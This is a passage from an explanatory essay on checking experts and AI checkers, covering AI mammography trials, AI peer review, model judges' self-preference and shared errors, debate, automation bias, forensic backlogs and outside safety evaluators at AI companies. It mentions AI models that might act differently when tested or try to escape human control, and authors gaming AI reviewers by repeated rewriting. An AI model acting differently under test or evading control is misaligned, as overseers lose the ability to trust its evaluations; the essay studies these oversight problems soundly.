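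Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed are the hardest to measure. To find them, the researchers waited for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The AI group's rate was 12 per cent lower, but the margin of error runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces missed cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20 per cent would count as no worse, and the result met that standard.

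This trial is an example of proper validation. Women were randomly assigned to screening with AI support or to existing practice, and the cancers that appeared later provided a check that did not depend on the software or the radiologists who had read the scans. Cancer charities and the Swedish government paid for the trial.

Even so, the trial validated one version of one product under one reading rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, compared that version with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. This improvement also changes which women get a second radiologist under the Swedish rule.

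Moving an AI system to a new place can matter as much as changing its version. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54.1 per cent of cancers, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. When 12 sites then ran it on new cases, without letting it affect patients' care, the scans differed enough from the old ones that the team had to reset the system's threshold.

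The software can also serve as an extra reader whose score the radiologists can't see. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Stockholm study in which a high AI score sent a mammogram to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. Among the 55,581 women in the study, two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with the AI found 261, and two radiologists with the AI found 269. Hiding the AI's score made it an independent check, as blind verification does for fingerprints.

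### AI reviews of scientific papers

Waiting two years to see which papers contained errors is impractical, so tests of AI peer review use weaker measures of success. The largest test took place at AAAI, an AI conference, in autumn 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers gave all 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review. The system read each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised and revised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 each. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers.

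In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, most clearly on spotting technical errors. They also said the AI reviews overemphasised minor points more and made more technical errors. Only 14 per cent of the committee members said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. The survey was voluntary, and a favourable rating is poor evidence that a review is correct.

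The organisers therefore also planted errors in published papers. The AI system caught 64 per cent of 783 planted errors, while a single plain request to the same kind of model caught 43 per cent. The system caught 76 per cent of errors about a paper's correctness but only 45 per cent of those about its significance. The test didn't measure how many sound passages the system wrongly criticised. Human reviewers also miss many errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at another conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw.

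AI can also help by commenting on reviewers' drafts. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at the ICLR conference in 2025, 27 per cent of reviewers who received AI comments revised their reviews. Judges found the reviews that had this help more informative, without knowing which ones they were. The reviewer still makes the judgment, so a bad suggestion does less harm.

Kim, Deng and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at ICML 2026. Some reviewers could use AI to understand papers and polish their writing, while others had to avoid it. The rule made almost no difference to scores or acceptance. But 22.5 per cent of the surveyed reviewers who had to avoid AI admitted using it, and 36.5 per cent of those with limited permission admitted using it in ways the rules forbade. Because many people in both groups used AI, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the rules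 than about the effect of AI.

AI reviews are more worrying when their scores affect decisions. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied reviews from ICLR 2026 and generated more of their own. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. AI reviewers also reused questions, and the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22 per cent of papers. Human scores correctly distinguished an accepted paper from a rejected one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for AI scores. That comparison favours human reviewers because their scores helped to decide which papers the conference accepted.

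A more serious weakness is that authors can exploit AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues asked a model to rewrite papers in response to an AI review, without any new research, and the AI scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Clearer writing may deserve a slightly better score, but an author can repeat the process until the score stops rising. Human reviewers also respond to style, but an author can't repeatedly test drafts on them in private before submitting.

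### Models that judge without a person

AI companies use language models to grade other models' answers, choose training data and watch for bad behaviour, often without a person reading each verdict. Models used this way may favour work like their own. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that recent models, given tasks from Epoch's work, preferred their own output to better human work.

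A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial (2026)* compared the rank each model gave its own medical answer with the rank outside models gave the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside models did, including models whose answers seldom came first. Hiding who wrote an answer changed this bias by only about 8 per cent, so it is a weak remedy. The models seem to favour answers that resemble what they would write.

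The bias isn't universal. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, three models on a grading panel showed no strong tendency to favour their own companies' models. The reason for the difference is unclear, so anyone who uses a model as a judge has to measure its bias on the specific task.

A model acting as a judge can also score other models unfairly without preferring its own answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models to mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The judge marked mistakes as correct when it shared them, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

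### Two systems that argue

Debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the systems being judged. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues gave two copies of a model a story and had them argue over a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but they could see quotations that a program had verified. Model judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without the debate, and human judges 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent.

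The verified quotations probably accounted for much of debate's benefit, because they gave the judge something to trust apart from the debaters. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of questions in the same year. It helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information. Opposing experts also gave mock jurors limited help.

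Debate also fails if both systems overlook the same flaw. When Nie and colleagues had copies of a model debate and vote on solutions from Hard2Verify, the copies rejected 71 per cent of the invalid solutions and no valid ones. Checking each alleged error separately raised the share of invalid solutions rejected to 81 per cent.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

If each of two checkers misses a share *p* of the errors and their mistakes are independent, both miss only *p*². Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they miss exactly the same errors. Each checker's misses have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the correlation adds *r* times that amount:

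P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 10 per cent, the share of errors that get past both checkers depends heavily on *r*.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Independent checkers |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | Average pair among ten open models comparing answers |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | Average pair among nine leading models judging sentences |
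| 0.5 | 5.5% | |
| 1 | 10.0% | The same checker twice |

The two measured correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

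*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

A panel of such models can't be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes, however many models it includes. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those 319. Independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together. The right answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ten human labels, treated the same way, were worth four to six votes.

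Other measurements point the same way:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5.
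- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Most of these tests used models that are now a year or more old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the finding about accurate models suggests that the mistakes they still make may overlap more.

Choosing checkers from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used a simple method to read truth judgments from the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly. Improving each checker's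 accuracy often matters more. If each checker misses 10 per cent of false claims and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, halving the correlation cuts the share that both miss from 5.5 to about 3.3 per cent, while halving each checker's miss rate cuts it to 2.6 per cent.

Panels of AI judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judging set-ups were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Kohli found that the best single model usually matched or beat a panel, but identifying that model requires a set of known answers.

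### What happens to the human reader

Including a person in the process protects against an AI's mistakes only if that person is willing and able to disagree with it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgment, makes disagreement less likely. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

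Experience helped, but even experts missed more than half of the errors. One remedy, as in fingerprint work, is to make the person record a judgment before seeing the AI's. This loses some of the time AI saves, because the person has to do the whole job.

A person's unaided skill may also decline. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight polyps. They compared examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

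The study doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse, because it compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. The centres were also busier in the second period, so fatigue may explain part of the drop. A longer trial could compare doctors who regularly work without AI with doctors who don't. Whether using AI weakens skills matters beyond medicine, because an expert who audits an AI checker has to be able to do the work without it.

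### Who checks the checker

If an AI system checks a proof, someone has to check the AI system. If another model does that, someone has to check that model too. The AAAI test had this problem, since one model wrote the planted errors and another decided whether each review had found them.

Known-answer tests are one way to avoid needing another checker for every checker. Staff mix items with established answers into ordinary work, as the Houston laboratory did with its mock cases, and count the checker's mistakes. They need to repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the kind of material changes. They also need to keep the items secret, or developers may tune the checker to them.

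The known answers used to test a checker can also be wrong. Expert annotators had judged 42 of the solutions in Hard2Verify to be valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined them and found that five were invalid, which a human expert confirmed. A checker that correctly rejected all five would have appeared to wrongly reject 12 per cent of the valid solutions, more than twice the allowed limit.

A random expert audit tests the checker on the material it handles. Suppose an AI system clears 10,000 items and experts re-examine 300 chosen at random. If they find six mistakes, the best estimate is 200 mistakes among all the cleared items (2 per cent), with a plausible range of about 70 to 430. If they find none, there could still be up to about 100. The experts also have to sample rejected items to estimate how many good ones the system threw out.

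A random audit measures how often errors occur but finds few of them. If one item in a set of 10,000 contains a disastrous error, a random sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. A court or hospital should therefore send its most consequential cases to an expert and use the random sample to decide how far to trust the rest. The AAAI organisers inspected the first 30 per cent of their reviews by hand before producing the others, which would catch a systematic fault but not one confined to a few unusual papers.

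Kohli cites a theorem by Florian Dorner and colleagues that limits how far institutions can replace expert labels with more AI, as they will be tempted to do. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the need for human-labelled data by more than half.

Some errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both must be wrong on one of them, and if two models both do so, they share an error. In written answers, such contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors, depending on the test. The method misses cases where a model answers both questions wrongly, because the two answers are consistent with each other.

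The need to check each checker with another ends most cleanly when an AI checker produces something that a person can confirm without trusting it. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, describes a system in which some AI agents write proofs and others review them. The system found a flaw in a published proof about protecting private data and gave a counterexample with three items, which a specialist can check by hand. Kulkarni says that the AI reviewers, much like human peer reviewers, improve the work but don't guarantee that it is correct.

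### Wider access from fewer suppliers

AI checkers could give many people their first real access to expertise. A conference paid far less than a specialist's fee for a review by an AI that could run code and search the literature. A shortage of radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, and the Swedish trial offers a tested way to manage with fewer. A cheap checker might have shown the man who disputed the Las Vegas casino footage which frames to examine, or that there was an innocent explanation. A checker can help in this way without being very accurate, because the other side has to answer any specific error it points to, and a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to dismiss.

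This argument is weaker when the checker gives only a conclusion without reasons. A defendant who is told only that the software found nothing suspicious has no more to question than subpostmasters had with Horizon.

AI checkers could also make dependence on a few companies harder to see. Someone who hires an expert knows whose opinion it is and can ask about training, fees and past mistakes. Thousands of editors, courts and hospitals may believe they have their own checkers when all of those checkers use the same few models. The measurements of shared errors suggest that even competing companies' models would often be wrong on the same cases. If one company changes its model, the error rate could change at once in every checker that uses it, possibly before anyone has repeated the tests.

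AI checking also raises conflicts of interest. OpenAI donated the computing for the AAAI reviews, and AAAI is a conference in OpenAI's own field. The organisers disclosed the donation, and nobody has shown that it affected a review, but a journal or court that relied on such gifts would find them hard to refuse.

Open models reduce some of these risks. Anyone can download one, keep the same version for years and test it without the maker's permission, so an error rate measured today would still apply to the same kind of material next year. They don't remove the dependence altogether, because OpenAI also made gpt-oss-120b, the open model in the OSVERIFY tests.

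## How many checkers there are, who pays them and how independent they are

Every AI checker needs people who can audit it, and those people usually have a queue of their own work. As an illustration, take a laboratory with 40 examiners who each spend 1,500 hours a year on casework. If an item takes 20 hours, they can finish

40 × 1,500 ÷ 20 = 3,000 items a year.

If police send 3,300 items, the laboratory falls 300 further behind every year. But people also wait when a laboratory has enough staff on paper, because items arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, with one examiner and random arrivals, the average wait, measured in examinations, is

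*u* ÷ (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of the examiner's capacity in use. At 80 per cent the wait is 4 examinations, or 80 working hours. At 95 per cent it is 19, or 380 hours, about a quarter of the examiner's working year.

That model describes a lone specialist. If forty examiners could each take any item and were busy 95 per cent of the time, the average wait would be only about seven hours, because one of them would nearly always be about to finish. A large fingerprint section works roughly like this. But a disputed voice recording may have to go to the region's only audio examiner, so people wait longer in a small specialism even if it has the same ratio of work to staff.

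### Backlogs in the United States and in England and Wales

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics counted 409 publicly funded crime laboratories in 2014, with about 14,300 full-time staff. They received about 3.8 million requests that year, and at the end of it about 570,000 requests had been waiting more than 30 days. DNA casework took 88 per cent longer in 2023 than in 2017, according to Project FORESIGHT, a West Virginia University programme that compares laboratories' costs and speed. More capacity doesn't always shorten the queue, because police send more samples when laboratories can test more. There seems to be no national count for work on phones and recordings, which police units outside the crime laboratories often examine.

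In England and Wales, the police inspectorate reported in 2022 that more than 25,000 phones, computers and other devices were waiting for examination. If each took 20 hours to examine, the backlog would keep 333 examiners busy for a year.

The government closed its own laboratory company, the Forensic Science Service, in 2012, when it was losing about £2 million a month. Police forces now do the work themselves or buy it from private companies. A House of Lords committee reported in 2019 that this market had shrunk from about £120 million in 2008 to between £50 million and £55 million. One of the larger suppliers, Key Forensic Services, collapsed in 2018, and police had to find emergency money to keep its cases moving. In 2019 a criminal cyberattack on Eurofins, the largest supplier, caused a backlog of about 20,000 samples. In 2025 a commission of parliamentarians and forensic experts said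 the sector was in a "graveyard spiral" and called for a national institute.

### What each side can afford

American specialists in audio and video commonly charge $200 to $500 an hour, so a 20-hour examination costs $4,000 to $10,000, not including testimony. A prosecutor can often have a police laboratory examine the same file for free. For a poor defendant in federal court, the law ordinarily limits spending to $2,400 per expert, a figure that officials raise in line with federal pay. A senior appeal judge must approve anything above that limit. In England, the legal aid rates that ministers set in 2013 allowed £72 an hour for a computer expert, and more only in exceptional cases.

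The US Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that states must provide a psychiatrist when a poor defendant's sanity is a serious issue in the trial. Lower courts disagree about how far that right extends to other experts.

The trial of Anthony Ray Hinton, whom an Alabama jury convicted of two murders in 1986, shows how a spending limit can leave a defendant with a poorly qualified expert. The prosecution relied on state examiners who matched six bullets to his mother's revolver. Hinton's lawyer wrongly believed that the court would pay no more than $1,000 for an expert, and hired the only one he could find at that price, a civil engineer who was blind in one eye and struggled with the microscope. The prosecutor told the jury about both problems. Three better-qualified experts later testified that they could not link the bullets to the revolver. The Supreme Court ruled in Hinton's favour in 2014, and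 Alabama released him the next year after nearly 30 years in prison.

### Inspectors inside the AI companies

Very few people can judge whether an advanced AI system is safe, and most of the evidence belongs to the company that built it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for staff of METR, the research group that ran the trial of developers with and without AI tools. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

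In late October, METR finished an assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

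Readers can't check that estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative for their conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers about the redactions, so they at least know how much is missing. Its staff could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

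OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, that none of the four can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

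Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a contract under which Transluce's staff have six weeks and take no payment. OpenAI approves each of them and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It may ask them to remove non-public information, and they may publish nothing about models that the company uses only internally, although the full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing about internal models is the most serious limit, because outsiders have no other way to learn about a system before its release. Apollo Research has more time, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement.

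### Six companies, one deadline and 35 people

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a company faces no penalty for missing the date, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). The companies set January dates for standards on internal controls, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The auditors will therefore start before anyone has settled what those controls should be.

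Nobody has published a count of people qualified for this work, but METR's size gives an idea. It had 35 staff in August and offered salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Barnes said it could raise enough to grow several times over but could not find the people. If all six companies wanted six evaluators on site, as Anthropic has, they would need 36 people, one more than METR's entire staff. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes the same shortage in relation to a Massachusetts proposal to give auditors early access to models and the power to question companies, and warns that training enough people may take longer than the proposal's supporters realise.

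Accounting firms can supply people who know how to audit, but few of those people know how an AI model might behave differently when it is being tested. The people who do know often come from the AI companies, as Barnes did from OpenAI. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others attack the evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in the dangers of AI.

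Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but the company still chooses the evaluator and can end the arrangement. There is good evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat that this matters. Factories there used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors repeatedly reported readings just below the legal limit. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid those auditors, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited polluted less.

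A common fund could pay AI auditors in the same way, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Repeating the measurements would be harder. Engineers can put a second probe in a chimney, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks people are talking about auditing before the science is ready for it, and that researchers can't develop safety standards from judgments whose basis they can't see. That is also an argument against heavy redaction, even by a company with honest reasons.

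### A class kept small on purpose

Governments sometimes want a shortage of experts, though most shortages are accidental. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and told the US government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, then asked both companies to pause such research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds Google to the companies involved and says it is unclear whether all of them paused. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

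Secrecy has a benefit here, as VandeHei reports that officials feared China could steal the work. If each person who knows a secret independently has, say, a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 10 per cent with ten people and 87 per cent with 200.

The companies answered on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They announced no pause and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, but they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written the day before that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts careful disclosure but wants research to continue, because people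 trust a cipher only after many independent experts have failed to break it. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her account of how people come to trust ciphers is standard among cryptographers.

Goldwasser and the companies agree that the research should continue, but outsiders can't check the companies' assurance that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat. Anyone can test a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key. An attack that only makes a cipher somewhat easier to break is much harder to confirm, and even a machine-checked proof often needs an expert to read the theorem, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when findings need the most reviewers.

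Experts working in secret have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong or untrustworthy. In the 1970s the NSA helped design the tables inside DES, the American encryption standard, and nobody would explain the design. Many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness, but around 1990 academic researchers published a powerful new attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that an NSA-backed random number generator could contain a back door. Leaked documents later strengthened the suspicion, and the standards agency NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. In both cases the public had to wait for people outside the small group to check the design.

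### Koppl's case for rivalry

In *Expert Failure* (2018), the economist Roger Koppl defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion, and argues that experts fail most often when the client can't choose a different one and when the expert decides for the client instead of advising. A police laboratory comes close to meeting both conditions. One laboratory normally examines the evidence, the defence can't choose which, and jurors tend to accept the result. Koppl and Meghan Sacks found that some American states collect laboratory fees from defendants only if a court convicts them, so a laboratory can earn money from a match.

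Koppl proposes what he calls rivalrous redundancy, in which police would send some evidence, chosen at random, to a second laboratory that competes with the first and doesn't know its answer. Examiners who expected such a check would take more care, and some mistakes would come to light. He also wants vouchers that let poor defendants hire their own experts. In a 2008 experiment, he and two colleagues showed people a shape and had them report it to someone who had to identify it. They gave some of the reporters a reason to misreport. Having several people report instead of one cut the error rate by about two-thirds. This supports the principle of redundancy, but the result may not carry over fully to evidence such as a smudged fingerprint, which may have no obvious right answer.

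Rival checkers help only if they want different things or don't know what the customer wants. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' risk of reoffending, and led some to believe they worked for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The participants did not choose their side and had only a short meeting with the lawyer, so experts who depend on one side for years of work may lean further. Koppl and a co-author have replied that a battle of experts needn't lower standards, since each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. That works well for a mistake such as an invented reference, but much less well when jurors can't follow the argument.

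In England, private laboratories competed for police contracts, largely on price, but didn't routinely re-examine each other's results. In 2017 police revealed that staff at one, Randox Testing Services, might have manipulated data in thousands of drug tests. Its competitors had not exposed this because nobody had paid them to check its results.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Blind re-examination has the best support. It worked in the Gujarat factories, and in the 2025 fingerprint study no two examiners made the same false match. But it also adds to the queue. If the illustrative laboratory receives 2,850 items a year, 95 per cent of its capacity, and starts re-examining one in ten, it can't keep up without hiring more people, and training them also takes up examiners' time.

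| Change at the laboratory | Examinations needed | Examinations possible | Capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,850 | 3,000 | 95% |
| Re-examine one item in ten | 3,135 | 3,000 | 104.5% |
| Train four recruits, which takes up two examiners' time | 2,850 | 2,850 | 100% |
| Recruits qualify | 2,850 | 3,300 | 86% |
| Recruits qualify and re-examination begins | 3,135 | 3,300 | 95% |

A laboratory under pressure will probably postpone training, because training takes staff off casework and the backlog grows at first. Firearms examiners typically train for about two years, so a government that wants more of them has to pay for the posts well before it sees any benefit. It could also fund the trainers separately so that casework continues. Nobody seems to have tested whether extra posts reduce errors as well as delays. In a field with a poor method, such as bite-mark analysis, they would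 only produce more bad evidence.

The evidence for publicly funded defence experts is indirect but strong. In Philadelphia, courts assigned one in five poor murder defendants to the public defenders' office roughly at random and the rest to private lawyers on low court fees. James Anderson and Paul Heaton found in 2012 that the public defenders cut the conviction rate by 19 per cent and the chance of a life sentence by 62 per cent, compared with the private lawyers. The defenders worked in teams and had better access to investigators and experts, but the study can't separate the effect of experts from that of better-paid lawyers with more time. Funding won't help a defendant if every suitable examiner works for the police, so training posts are needed too.

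Crime laboratories independent of the police have a mixed record. Houston moved its laboratory out of the police department in 2014 after years of scandal, and its managers then introduced blind tests, which few police laboratories run. Washington, DC, created an independent forensic department in 2012, but it lost its accreditation in 2021 after a dispute over a mistaken bullet comparison that managers had tried to cover up. Independence made blind testing easier to introduce in Houston, but it didn't give anyone in Washington's department a reason to admit a mistake. An outside laboratory that had received a random share of Washington's cases would not have been protecting its own mistake.

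## Public trust when few people can check

Few people in Washington could have checked the bullet comparison that contributed to the city's forensic department losing its accreditation. People who can't check a piece of evidence, such as a video, have to decide whether to trust the evidence itself, the checkers who call it genuine, and the court or newspaper that relies on those checkers. A juror can believe an examiner who vouches for a video and still think the court treats poor defendants unfairly. General surveys about trust in "the courts" or "the media" are therefore a poor guide to whether people will believe a particular recording.

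### Trust and trustworthiness

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill objected to the common call for more trust. She wants people to trust only those people and institutions that are trustworthy, which depends on honesty, competence and reliability. The jurors who heard Roy Meadow's figure of one in 73 million would have judged Sally Clark's case better if they had trusted him less.

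O'Neill also doubts that surveys reveal much about trust, because people tell pollsters that they distrust an institution and then rely on it every day. She does not think publishing more documents is enough either, since outsiders may be unable to assess them. A laboratory's blind-test results would be more useful to a juror than its full case files, because a juror can understand a count of mistakes.

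### When a politician calls a true story fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend". They predicted that as people learned how good deepfakes had become, false claims that genuine recordings were fake would become more believable.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals in which a politician who had since left office said something offensive or embarrassing. They were then randomly assigned to see either no response or an invented reply that called the story fake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

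| Scandal | Reply | Compared with | Change in support, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Nobody can tell what is true | Silence | +0.17 |
| Text | Opponents are to blame | Silence | +0.21 |
| Video, 2021 | Either | Silence | No significant change |
| Video, 2022 | Nobody can tell what is true | Silence | No significant change |
| Video, 2022 | Opponents are to blame | Silence | +0.14 |
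| Text | Nobody can tell what is true | Apology | +0.10 |
| Text | Nobody can tell what is true | Plain denial | +0.06, not significant |

In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a claim that it was fake. In another experiment, a fact check removed the politicians' gain from such claims.

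The comparison with a plain denial matters most for the theory. If calling a story fake works no better than saying "I didn't do it", politicians may just be benefiting from lying as they did long before AI. Schiff and colleagues note that public awareness of fakes may also have made plain denials more effective, a possibility their design could not test.

The 2022 video experiment repeated the 2021 one exactly and produced only one new effect, which appeared when the politician blamed opponents. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent. The 2022 experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, so it is unclear which change caused the new effect.

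In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) report a much larger effect for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They told participants to imagine seeing it online with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians averaged 4.4 and 4.1 when they falsely called the clip a deepfake, and about 3.0 when they apologised.

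The apology probably explains more of that gap than the lie does. An apology admits the offence, and no group in the experiment saw the clip without a reply. Participants' greater suspicion that the clip was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points). The false claim did make people doubt a genuine video, which is harmful, but the experiment can't show that falsely calling a clip a deepfake works better than saying nothing.

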